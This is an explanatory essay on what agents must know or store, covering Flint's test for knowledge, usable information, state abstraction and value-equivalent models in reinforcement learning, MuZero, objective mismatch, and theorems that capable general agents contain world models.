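The general test is to "kidnap" an agent, put it into many environments similar to its own, and compare its performance with how it would have performed had it started there. The larger the shortfall, the more the agent had learned about its original environment. The bumping kart's steady times are not an advantage, because real turns don't change direction while someone is driving round them.

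The test has a flaw that Flint doesn't discuss. Suppose a kart picks up mud on a wet track. If we move it to a dry track, it will be slower than if it had always been there, but the mud on its wheels is not knowledge of the wet track. We could fix this by also requiring that whatever the agent has picked up helps it in its original environment. The mud doesn't help on either track, but the modelling kart's plan meets this condition because it makes the right turn faster.

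### A map that nobody uses

Flint's own counterexample is a ship whose crew accurately maps a coast. The ship sinks before anyone else sees the map, and nobody ever acts on it. By the test, there was no knowledge on board, because nobody was doing anything that depended on the map. But anyone aboard could have seen the map getting more complete, and it would be strange to deny that the crew was accumulating knowledge just because nobody used it later. Flint ends without a definition that satisfies him.

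A commenter pointed out that the same argument applies to the recording kart. We could take out its hard drive and find accurate recordings of the track, just as we could board the ship and find an accurate map. If the map contains knowledge although nobody uses it, so does the hard drive. The commenter thought Flint had failed to distinguish how much knowledge something contains from how easily a particular agent can extract it. On this view, the map and the hard drive both contain knowledge, but they differ in how much computation a reader needs to extract it. A helmsman can steer by a map almost immediately, but someone with the kart's sensor data has to work out the shape of the track first.

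The same commenter suggested defining accessible knowledge relative to the reader. A map contains accessible knowledge about a coast for a helmsman to the extent that she can adjust her steering to the coast by looking at the map instead of the coast. If she had 10,000 hours of video from passing ships instead of a map, she might eventually work out the shape of the coast, but she couldn't steer by it until then. The video therefore gives her some accessible knowledge, but less than the map.

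The commenter also found a difficulty with this definition. A helmsman on the other side of the world has no reason to steer by this map, so we would have to imagine giving her a different goal to find out whether she could use it. Whether she will use the map depends on her interests as well as her ability to extract information from it.

Flint is uneasy about making knowledge depend on a reader, because a painstaking history of a battle seems objectively better than a careless one. But we can accept that the history's accuracy doesn't depend on who reads it and still say that it is more usable for someone who knows the language.

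### What a calculation cannot add

The data-processing inequality explains why Flint's vacuum gains no mutual information by building a model. In words, a model computed from a record alone can't contain more information about the world than the record does. If Y is something in the world, X is a record, and t(X) is anything computed from it, then:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A model computed from a record can't reveal more about the world than the record does. Anyone who has the record can compute the model, so having both reveals exactly as much as having the record alone, and having only the model can't reveal more than having both.

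Suppose a kart has three cameras, and each reports whether the next turn is left or right. Both directions are equally likely, and each camera is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Together, the three reports provide about 0.59 bits of information about the turn. If the kart keeps only the majority answer, it has about 0.52 bits, because it can no longer tell unanimous reports from split ones. If it keeps the number of cameras that reported "right", it still has all 0.59 bits, because the cameras are equally reliable and it doesn't matter which of them disagreed. So a model can be smaller than the record without losing information about the question it was made for.

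The word "alone" matters because a navigator who draws a chart from the film may also use what she remembers from an earlier voyage, and the chart can then contain information that the film doesn't. That information came from other observations, not from drawing the chart.

### What a calculation can add

The inequality assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with one who can use only certain methods of prediction. They call the set of available methods V. We can score a method by its surprise in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average surprise about Y that any method in V can achieve without the record, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest it can achieve with it. The usable information is the difference:

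I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V includes every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be free to ignore the record. But it is an average, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) discusses a version for single cases that can be negative. For example, if a report lowers the probability a reader gives to the truth from 0.5 to 0.2, its usable information in that case is about −1.3 bits.

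A calculation can add usable information. Suppose a marshal can switch the next turn between left and right by pulling a lever. The turn starts as a left, and in each of the last 1,000 minutes he was equally likely to pull the lever or not. A log shows what he did each minute. The turn is now a right if he pulled the lever an odd number of times, so the log contains the full 1 bit about its direction. But a driver who has time to read only ten entries learns nothing about the direction. She would learn nothing even from 999 entries, because the remaining one is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

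This driver's best prediction is 50–50 with or without the log, so the log gives her 1 − 1 = 0 bits of usable information about the turn. If somebody adds up the entries and writes "right" on a board, she can read the answer, and the usable information rises to 1 − 0 = 1 bit. By Shannon's measure, the log and the board contain the same amount of information about the turn.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But a person or a language program can use only the plain version, so decryption creates usable information. They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully says that processing makes existing information more usable rather than creating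 new information. The inequality still holds for mutual information, but usable information is a different quantity and need not obey it.

Two records can also differ in how much usable information each gives about the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is apparently very hard. An agent with limited computing power that might need either the primes or the product should therefore store the primes.

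Xu and colleagues tested their measure on 20-frame videos of two moving digits. When the digits moved according to fixed rules, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so mutual information could not be used to order the frames. But a neural network with limited abilities could generally predict a frame better from a nearby one than from a distant one. Xu and colleagues used this difference to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart. When the movement was partly random, they recovered the order of the whole video.

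In another experiment, they looked at data that had been processed to hide a sensitive attribute, such as a person's race or gender. On three datasets, the processing worked well against the kind of neural network it was designed to defeat, but other networks could still extract the attribute. Similarly, the recordings made by Flint's vacuum may contain almost no usable information about psychology for the vacuum itself, but a great deal for a more capable program that obtains them later.

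*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the related point that a representation can contain a lot of information about something in a form too complicated for a particular reader to use. This describes the recording kart's hard drive well. But it isn't the definition Flint was looking for, because measuring usable information requires specifying a reader, and he didn't want to assume that there were any.

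We also have to specify Y. The driver's board is a good model for someone who wants to know the direction of the turn, but not for someone studying how often marshals pull levers. Like other measures in bits, usable information doesn't rank subjects by importance, so an agent needs another way to choose which answers to have ready. An agent with a single goal can choose a very narrow set of answers.

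### What each form offers

Experiments have to show how well records and models work in practice, but in principle a record has the advantage that the agent can reinterpret it. Suppose the kart's first and third cameras report "right" and its second reports "left", which gives the kart a credence of 0.8 in a right turn. Then a mechanic discovers that the second camera is wired backwards, so its reports are reversed. If the kart kept all three reports, it can treat them as unanimous, and its credence rises to about 0.98. If it kept only the majority verdict, it no longer has the second camera's report to correct, and its credence falls to 0.70.

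Keeping the number of cameras that reported "right" doesn't help either. That number lost no information as long as the cameras were equally reliable. But now it matters which camera disagreed, and the kart's credence falls to about 0.69. So an agent can be sure that a model has lost no information only if it is sure of the assumptions it used to make the model.

A record can also help answer questions that nobody had thought of when it was made. A chart made for steering might leave out the seabirds nesting on the cliffs, and anyone who later wanted to count them would need the film.

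A model's advantage is that it is ready when the agent needs it. A driver who can read five entries of the marshal's log per second needs 200 seconds to work out which way the turn goes, and she may reach the turn in ten. Even when there is no hurry, 50 drivers who each read the log will spend 10,000 seconds in total, while one person could tally the entries for all of them in 200. But if the race is cancelled, that person will have wasted 200 seconds, and it would have been better to wait until a driver asked.

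## What a single goal allows an agent to discard

Suppose each parcel arriving at a depot is going north or south, is heavy or light, is fragile or sturdy, and is wrapped in blue paper or not. The 16 combinations are equally likely, so identifying a parcel's combination takes 4 bits. A robot drops each parcel down a northern or a southern chute and earns 1 point if it picks the right one. The robot needs only the 1 bit that gives the parcel's region, and would earn no more by remembering the other 3.

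Which bits the robot stores matters more than how many. If the robot remembered everything except the region, it would have three times as much information but would pick the right chute only half the time.

It is harder to tell what an agent can discard when its choices affect what happens later. Computer scientists usually describe such problems with states, actions and rewards. A state is a complete description of the situation. Each action brings a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. An abstraction groups states and treats all the states in a group as the same, just as the robot treats the 16 kinds as two.

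### Five ways of grouping states

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) describes five conditions for grouping states, which come from *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem of the kind just described, with states, actions and rewards. Each condition in the table is looser than the one above it, so it allows larger groups. "Planning" means working out a policy from a known model, and "learning" means Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and adjusts it after every reward.

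| What the states in a group must share | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Each action's reward, and its chance of leading to each group | Optimal | Optimal |
| Each action's value under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Each action's value if the best actions follow | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Finds the best actions, but the estimates may never settle |
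| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives the strictest condition in symbols. Two states s₁ and s₂ can share a group only if, for every action a and every group G:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′|s₁, a) = Σ T(s′|s₂, a)

Here R is the reward, T is the probability of moving to a new state s′, and both sums cover the states s′ in G.

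The robot's two groups meet this condition if each parcel is independent of the one before. But suppose a parcel in blue paper always comes just before a southern one. The strictest condition then requires the robot to track the paper, because blue paper means a southern parcel comes next. Preserving values under every policy also requires tracking it, because a robot that always used the northern chute would score nothing on the parcel after a blue one. But a robot that always takes the best actions will sort the next parcel correctly wherever it is going, so it can ignore the paper and still preserve each action's value.

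In an example from Walsh and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid and can stop to change a colour or a counter, neither of which helps it. If each has 10 settings, there are 100 states per position. Changing the counter always carries the same penalty, so the agent can ignore the counter's setting. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour, so to know the value of every action, the agent needs 10 states per position, one for each colour. But changing the colour is never the best action, so an agent that stores only the best action and its value needs only one state per position.

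Keeping only the best action can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose a robot can drive to either of two depots. At both, the best action is to press a green button, which earns 10 points at the first depot and 2 at the second. The robot loses 1 point by driving to the first and none by driving to the second. If it groups the depots because they share a best action, both roads lead to the same place in its model. It then takes the road to the second depot and earns 2 points instead of 9. It would have kept the depots separate if it had also stored the value of the best action.

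When an agent groups states that share only their best action and its value, its estimates may not settle. A worse action can have different values in different states of the group, so the estimate for that action depends on which states the agent has visited recently. This does less harm than it might, because none of those values is higher than the best action's.

All these conditions require an exact match, which is little help in a world where no two situations are exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) makes this point and studies groups of states that are only nearly the same. According to *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022), an agent that observes only groups of states also loses the usual guarantees about the accuracy of its learned model.

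### Models that give the same values

An agent can also simplify its model of what will happen next, and even get some of it wrong without doing any worse. The computer scientists Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain when this is safe. Many planning methods start with a guess about the value of each state and repeatedly update it:

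new value of a state = expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A value function assigns a value to every state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and value function in those sets.

Suppose pulling a lever earns 1 point and leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Room A has a value of 4 and room B has a value of 8. An agent's model wrongly predicts that the lever always leads to room C, which has a value of 6. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, both the true model and the wrong one give pulling the lever a value of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The error does no harm as long as the rooms keep these values. If the value of room C fell to 2, the wrong model would give 2.8, while the true model would still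 give 6.4.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one is left. For example, in a world with 10 states and 2 actions, a complete table of transition probabilities has 180 numbers that can vary independently. If a model must give the right updates for 5 linearly independent value functions, and for policies that cover both actions, at most 100 numbers can still vary independently, and 10 such value functions determine the whole table.

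This matters most when an agent can't represent its world exactly. Grimm and colleagues show that the most accurate model an agent can represent may give wrong updates even when a less accurate one would give the right ones. In small tasks such as navigating four rooms and catching a falling object, they collected data from random actions, fitted some models for accuracy and others for value equivalence, and used each to find a policy. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had to be very simple.

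### A program that didn't have to predict the board

The best-known demonstration came a year earlier. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's program MuZero. An earlier program, AlphaZero, came with the rules of its board games and used them to look ahead. MuZero had to learn its own model, but the model didn't have to predict what the board or the screen would look like.

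MuZero turns the current position into a set of numbers. For each move it considers, it calculates a new set and uses it to predict the immediate reward, the value of the resulting position and which moves to consider next. During training, it compares these predictions over short stretches of past games with the rewards it received, how the game went and the moves its search had favoured. The numbers don't have to represent the board in any recognizable way, provided the predictions are good.

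MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. Across 57 Atari games, it had a median score of 2,041%, where 100% is the score of human testers, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of the games. In Go, it trained with only about 0.1 seconds per move, but when given up to 10 seconds per move, it played as well as a program that searched with the real rules.

So an agent can plan extremely well with a model that was not trained to describe the world. MuZero beat SimPLe, a program that predicted whole screens, in every Atari game, but the two also differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much MuZero gained by leaving things out. Grimm and colleagues' small experiments are better evidence because they compared models fitted to the same data.

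MuZero's goal determined what it predicted, but its predictions still had to be accurate. This fits the mixed view that an agent should use its interests to decide which questions to ask and the evidence to decide how to answer them.

The goal allowed MuZero to leave details out of its model, but this doesn't mean it could have thrown away the games it learned from. MuZero stored raw records of its past games and trained on them, and one version searched old games again with its improved model. With 200 million frames of play per Atari game, that version had a median score of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier program given the same amount of play.

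### When better predictions lead to worse decisions

A model that predicted everything about a parcel except its region would be more accurate overall than one that predicted only the region, but the robot would sort worse using the first model.

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged robot run. They compared 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and measured accuracy by the probability each model assigned to what happened next. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when they were tested on data from expert performances, but accuracy and reward showed no clear relationship when the test data covered the full range of possible situations.

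Lambert and colleagues also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and altered it to perform worse without becoming less accurate. They changed only the last layer of the network, which held about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the measured accuracy rose slightly. A good accuracy score therefore can't rule out such failures. Because the researchers deliberately searched for this model, the result doesn't show how often such failures happen by chance.

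A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a model's accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions it leads to. A perfect model would not have this problem, but an agent with limited data and memory will make errors somewhere, and an overall accuracy score gives the same weight to an error that ruins a decision as to one that makes no difference.

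### How much an agent should learn

Even learning the best action can take too long. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) uses Shannon's rate-distortion theory to calculate how much an agent can leave unlearned if it accepts a slightly worse result. The theory gives the fewest bits that keep the average error within a chosen limit. If the parcel robot must always be right, it needs 1 bit per parcel. If it can be wrong about 11% of the time, it needs only about half a bit on average, because the entropy of a yes-or-no question with an 11% chance of "yes" is about 0.5 bits, and this is subtracted from the original 1 bit.

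Arumugam and Van Roy apply this to what an agent learns about its world. The agent chooses a target, which is an action it will try to identify, by minimizing:

bits needed to identify the target + β × expected squared shortfall in reward

The shortfall, or regret, is how much less the target earns than the best action. β is how much the designer cares about shortfalls compared with ease of learning.

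Suppose a driver can take any of 64 routes to work, 8 over each of 8 bridges, and each route is equally likely to be the fastest. The other routes over the fastest route's bridge take 2 minutes longer, and routes over the other bridges take 10 minutes longer. She could try to find the fastest route, find only its bridge and always take the first route over it, or pick a route without learning anything.

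| Target | Bits | Average squared delay | Total if β = 0.01 | Total if β = 0.1 | Total if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | **6.0** | **6.0** |
| First route over the right bridge | 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | **3.4** | 6.5 |
| Any route | 0 | 87.9 | **0.9** | 8.8 | 87.9 |

Of these three targets, she should learn the fastest route if β is 1, only the right bridge if β is 0.1, and nothing if β is 0.01.

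Arumugam and Van Roy also prove a limit on how much reward their agent can expect to lose over T choices. For any target, the expected total regret is at most:

2√(Γ × T × I) + 2Tε

Here I is the number of bits needed to identify the target, ε is the square root of its expected squared shortfall, and Γ limits how much squared regret the agent accepts for each bit it gains. The first part, from learning the target, grows more slowly than T, while the second, from settling for less than the best, grows in proportion to T. An exact target is therefore more worthwhile for an agent that will make many choices. The proof sets β to T/Γ, so β also rises with the number of choices.

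The agent recalculates its target after every observation. Arumugam and Van Roy tested it on simulated problems, including one with 250 options with unknown chances of success. For some values of β, the agent settled on a good enough option sooner than it could have found the best one. For others, it found the best option faster than Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. But the analysis assumes that actions have no delayed consequences, so it doesn't cover games such as chess, where a sacrifice can lead to a win many moves later.

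### What people notice in a maze

People also seem to leave out details that don't affect their plans. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked 161 people to move a dot through 12 on-screen mazes, each with a goal and seven visible obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

Ho and colleagues predicted the ratings by scoring every possible set of obstacles a person might keep in mind. To score a set, they took the utility, in the real maze, of the plan the person would make with only those obstacles in mind, and subtracted 1 for each obstacle. Each step through the maze also lowers the score by 1. So keeping an obstacle in mind raises the score by 3 if it saves 4 steps, and lowers it by 1 if it saves none.

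The participants were generally more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would keep in mind. But this might have been because people notice whatever is close to their route, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. Another 78 people planned and moved through these mazes, then saw pairs of obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted how accurate they were and how confident they felt.

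Two other groups did tasks that didn't require planning. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns while doing something unrelated, and another group of 80 followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The theory still helped predict what the planners remembered after Ho and colleagues controlled for these groups' answers. In another version, the obstacles were hidden until people moved a mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones the theory picked out.

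Planning might still have affected people's memories in another way, for example if they tried out routes in their heads and remembered whichever obstacles got in the way. Ho and colleagues compared their theory with ten alternative predictors, including some based on this kind of search, and found that it was among the two most important predictors for all nine measures. This is strong evidence that people's goals affect which details they represent, at least in small mazes where everything they need is in front of them.

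### Knowing what matters before learning it

The most obvious objection is that an agent has to know which details matter before it can leave out the rest. Ho and colleagues found the best set of obstacles to consider by making a plan for every possible set, which for seven obstacles means 2^7 = 128 plans. A person who did this would work much harder than someone who planned once with all seven obstacles in mind. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people do this, and they leave open how people find a good set.

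The same problem affects the looser ways of grouping states. To group states by the value of their best actions, an agent first has to work out those values, which largely means solving the task. Jong and Stone write in a set of slides that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies."

Their answer is to discover which details matter in easy tasks and use the result in harder ones. In a similar proposal by Walsh and colleagues, an agent solves several sample tasks, keeps every feature that mattered in any of them, and ignores the rest in new tasks. Suppose the agent spends 100 hours on each of five samples, and the simpler description then saves 20 hours on each new task. The agent recovers the 500 hours after 25 new tasks. But if it has seen too few samples, or the new task is unusual, it might ignore something it needs.

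An agent can also choose an abstraction from a list of candidates. A coarse abstraction needs less data but may leave out something important. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a statistical test to make this choice when data is limited, though their guarantee depends on assumptions about the candidates.

An agent can also learn what matters while it learns the task. The parcel robot could start by looking at all four features and finding out after each parcel which chute was right. After ten parcels, the region would have matched the right chute every time. There is only about a 0.6% chance that any of the other three features would have predicted the chute equally well, so the robot could almost certainly discard them. MuZero learned what to represent in a similar way, from rewards and the results of its own searches,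 but it used 20 billion frames of play for its best Atari results.

### Errors that don't affect the score

An agent that keeps only what its goal requires may also fail to notice mistakes that don't affect that goal. Suppose the robot handles fragile parcels as roughly as the rest and breaks many of them. It earns points only for using the right chute, so its score stays perfect and it has no reason to track which parcels are fragile. A second goal, such as stacking the parcels by weight, would require information it has discarded.

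The robot can run into trouble even with its original goal. Suppose that during its first month every northern parcel comes in blue paper and no southern one does. The robot could then sort perfectly by colour and ignore the region. If the senders later started choosing their paper at random, it would be right only half the time. It might notice that its score had fallen, but if it had kept only the colours of past parcels, it couldn't tell from its records that the region had been the better guide.

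Lambert and colleagues found a related weakness in their cart models. Models trained only on data gathered during the task were inaccurate across much of the range of possible situations. The researchers also tried to focus the models on what mattered by giving more weight to situations close to an expert's path, which helped when there was little data. But the models did worse if all their training data came from too close to that path, because they failed when the cart strayed from it. This method also requires knowing the best path in advance, so the first objection applies here too.

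*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It accepts that a model that fits only the agent's current behaviour is often good enough for a single task, but considers this narrow fit a critical problem when the environment changes. One possible remedy it discusses is to store past experience and choose what to train on by more than one rule. The parcel robot could then practise sorting with the parcels that most affect its score, while its model kept learning from the others.

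## What unknown and changing goals require an agent to keep

The parcel robot can ignore everything except a parcel's region as long as its only job is to pick the right chute. Suppose the depot gives it a second job, putting each parcel on one of four shelves: heavy and fragile, heavy and sturdy, light and fragile, or light and sturdy. Every shelf takes parcels for both regions, so knowing the region doesn't help the robot choose a shelf. The second job requires 2 bits per parcel, and the two jobs together require 3. If the robot stored only the region, and the parcels are now in identical crates, it will choose the right shelf only a quarter of the time.

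A third job, such as collecting blue paper for recycling, would also require the fourth bit. The more jobs the robot might have to do, the closer it comes to needing all four bits. If each job depends on one of the four features, chosen at random, then one job requires 1 bit, five jobs require about 3.1 bits on average, and ten require about 3.8.

An agent that can't predict its goals may do best to keep whatever it has found to be true, because any of it might become useful. A pragmatic criterion might therefore recommend nearly the same things as an epistemic one.

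### From varied goals to accuracy

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent often has to decide what to store before it knows which goals the information will serve.
2. If it stores the same description for two situations and can't look again, it will have to act the same way in both.
3. For any two situations that its evidence can tell apart, there is some possible goal for which no single act is best in both.
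4. So an agent that has to do as well as it can at every possible goal must keep every distinction that its evidence supports.

A few goals can have this effect. Four yes-or-no jobs, one for each feature, are enough to make the robot distinguish all 16 kinds of parcel.

Philosophers have made similar arguments about people and animals. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig suggests that people need a concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. At first, someone wants an informant who is reliable enough for her current purposes. But people also store information for later and pass it on to others whose purposes they can't foresee. A villager who says that a bridge is safe may be thinking of a child on foot, while the next person to rely on her word may have a loaded cart. Craig thinks that people therefore come to want information good enough for almost any user,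 and that the concept of knowledge becomes independent of any one person's needs.

Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) is about how minds like ours could have evolved. An insect that runs whenever it feels a puff of air has a detector linked to one response. Sterelny contrasts such detectors with what he calls decoupled representations, which keep track of something in the world without being linked to any particular action. Someone who knows where a wasps' nest is, for example, can avoid it, warn a friend or go back at night to destroy it.

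If these arguments work, accuracy is an embedded goal in Willoughby's sense, because it promotes so many other goals. But neither Craig nor Sterelny proves that varied goals require accuracy. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove it.

### The good regulator theorem

In the best-known attempt, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claim that any regulator that controls a system as well and as simply as possible must have the same structure as that system. A thermostat, for example, regulates the temperature of a room.

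Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, so the best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator can bring a room to either 15 or 20 degrees in cold weather. If it sometimes produces one and sometimes the other, the temperature is less predictable than if it always produced whichever is more common overall. So the best regulator always produces the same outcome in the same weather. If two settings lead to the same temperature, switching between them doesn't make the temperature more predictable, and the simplest regulator uses only one. Its setting then depends on the weather in a fixed way, which Conant and Ashby count as being a model of the weather.

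John Wentworth's post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) objects that this is a very weak notion of a model. A device that merely copied its input would qualify, and so would a controller that used the same setting in all conditions, if that setting was always best. The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't need to infer it.

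Predictable outcomes may not be good ones, either. A commenter on the same post imagines a regulator that could try to clean the streets but wouldn't always succeed. If it does nothing, the streets are always full of rubbish, so it counts as a good regulator. Another commenter replies that "good" here means good at keeping things regular. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it makes the theorem less relevant to agents with goals.

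More recent critics agree that the theorem doesn't show what its title claims. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that its definition of a model covers systems that don't use one, so it provides no evidence that agents need models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that researchers have built many artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model, but prove that an observer can always *interpret* a successful regulator as having one.

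### When the task comes after the storage

Wentworth's repair is to separate what the agent observes from what it has to do. The agent first receives some data and stores something. Later it learns what its task is, and it has to act using only the task and what it stored. He proves that the agent must store a model if four conditions hold:

- It makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
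- It receives the data before it learns the task, and has to carry the information forward.
- It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The tasks are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data support different credences about the system, at least one task has a different best strategy for each.

Under these conditions, what the agent stores is equivalent to its credences about the system, given the data.

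Suppose the parcel robot scans each parcel in the morning and learns its task in the afternoon. Two scans differ in brightness, but both support a credence of 0.8 that the parcel is fragile, and they support the same credences about everything else. The robot can store the same thing for both, because no task about the parcels would make it treat them differently. But if one scan supports a credence of 0.8 and another 0.9, and the task might be to pad any parcel that is more than 85% likely to be fragile, the robot has to store something different for each.

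So even an agent that could face any task can discard its raw scans once it has its credences, but only if the later tasks are about the parcels and the robot learns nothing new about the scans. When the mechanic found that the go-kart's camera was wired backwards, the kart needed its original reports to correct its credence. An agent could prepare for this by also storing credences about its cameras, but it would have to think of such faults in advance.

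The fourth condition is also very demanding. The robot would need to distinguish credences of 0.80 and 0.81 only if some task depended on the difference. If padding at 85% were the only task that involved fragility, the robot would need only 1 bit, recording whether its credence was above that threshold. If storage were free, the robot could keep every scan and work out its credences when it needed them.

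### What competent behaviour gives away

A more ambitious theorem starts from how well an agent behaves and does not assume that its storage is limited. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can pursue goals with several steps, such as going to the kitchen, cleaning it, and then returning to a charger. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

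Richens and colleagues show how to extract such a model by giving the agent choices. Suppose a worn gate sends parcels to the left bay with probability 0.7, and the robot must use it ten times. We ask the robot to choose between getting *at most r* parcels into the left bay and getting *more than r*. An ideal robot would choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance of success, over "at most 6". But it would choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance, over "more than 7". We can infer from this switch that the gate's probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 uses, we could narrow this to between 0.694 and 0.704.

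The theorem also covers agents that are less than ideal. Let P be the true probability of a transition. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in the extracted probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.23 for goals of up to 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 100. If the agent does only 10% as well as possible on goals of up to 1,000 steps, the error is still below 0.07. So an agent that can achieve long goals at all must, in this sense, have an accurate model.

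The result is weaker for rare events. If the gate jams with probability 0.001, an agent that does 90% as well as possible at goals of up to 100 steps could be wrong about that probability by almost 0.005, so it might treat a jam as impossible or as several times more likely than it is.

Agents that care only about the next step don't need such a model. Suppose gate A sends a parcel to the left bay 70% of the time and gate B does so 20% of the time. A short-sighted robot that wants the parcel in the left bay will use gate A, but it would also do so if the figures were 30% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't work out anything about the size of these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

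The method was tested in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent learned to achieve longer goals, the average error in the extracted model fell at about the rate the theorem suggests. The error fell even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can reach every state from every other and always observes the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden worlds and to agents that act partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the guarantee for every goal with good average performance on a family of betting tasks, and proves that such an agent must also have a predictive internal state.

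A single goal reveals much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who knows only which policy is best for one reward in a world. If the world has n states and m actions, the policy gives her n log₂ m bits of information about it. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full model could contain 1,900 independent probabilities. As with Grimm and colleagues' value-equivalent models, it takes a variety of demands to rule out every model except the true one.

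It is less clear that a capable agent has a world model in the ordinary sense. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. The policy might determine the model without storing it in a form the agent can use in the time it has to act. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" now has many different meanings, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. The theorem is therefore good evidence about how much a capable agent must have learned, but not about the form in which it stores what it learned.

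### Models in pieces

The theorem's premise may also be too strong for any realistic agent. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no agent with limited resources is good at everything. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses actions based only on its current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. This might happen because small shortfalls compound. If a robot does one step 99% as well as possible, it does only about 37% as well as possible (0.99^100) on a goal that requires that step 100 times in a row.

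Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, its behaviour implies an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, however badly it does on other goals. For a probability of 0.7, goals of up to 100 steps and a 10% shortfall, their limit on the error is about 0.03, less than half the general theorem's limit. But their test takes the true probability as an input, so whoever runs it must already know the answer.

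They also point out that success often depends on a few critical steps. On a website, for example, a program may have to log in and submit a form correctly but can be completely wrong about pages it never visits. An agent with many goals may therefore know some parts of its world very well and others hardly at all.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion about worlds that vary without the agent being told. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor to a fork, where it has to go up or down to reach its goal. The controls for "up" and "down" are swapped in some episodes, but the fork always looks the same. They prove that if two such worlds require different actions at the same place, any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them, though it can forget differences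 that never change what it should do.

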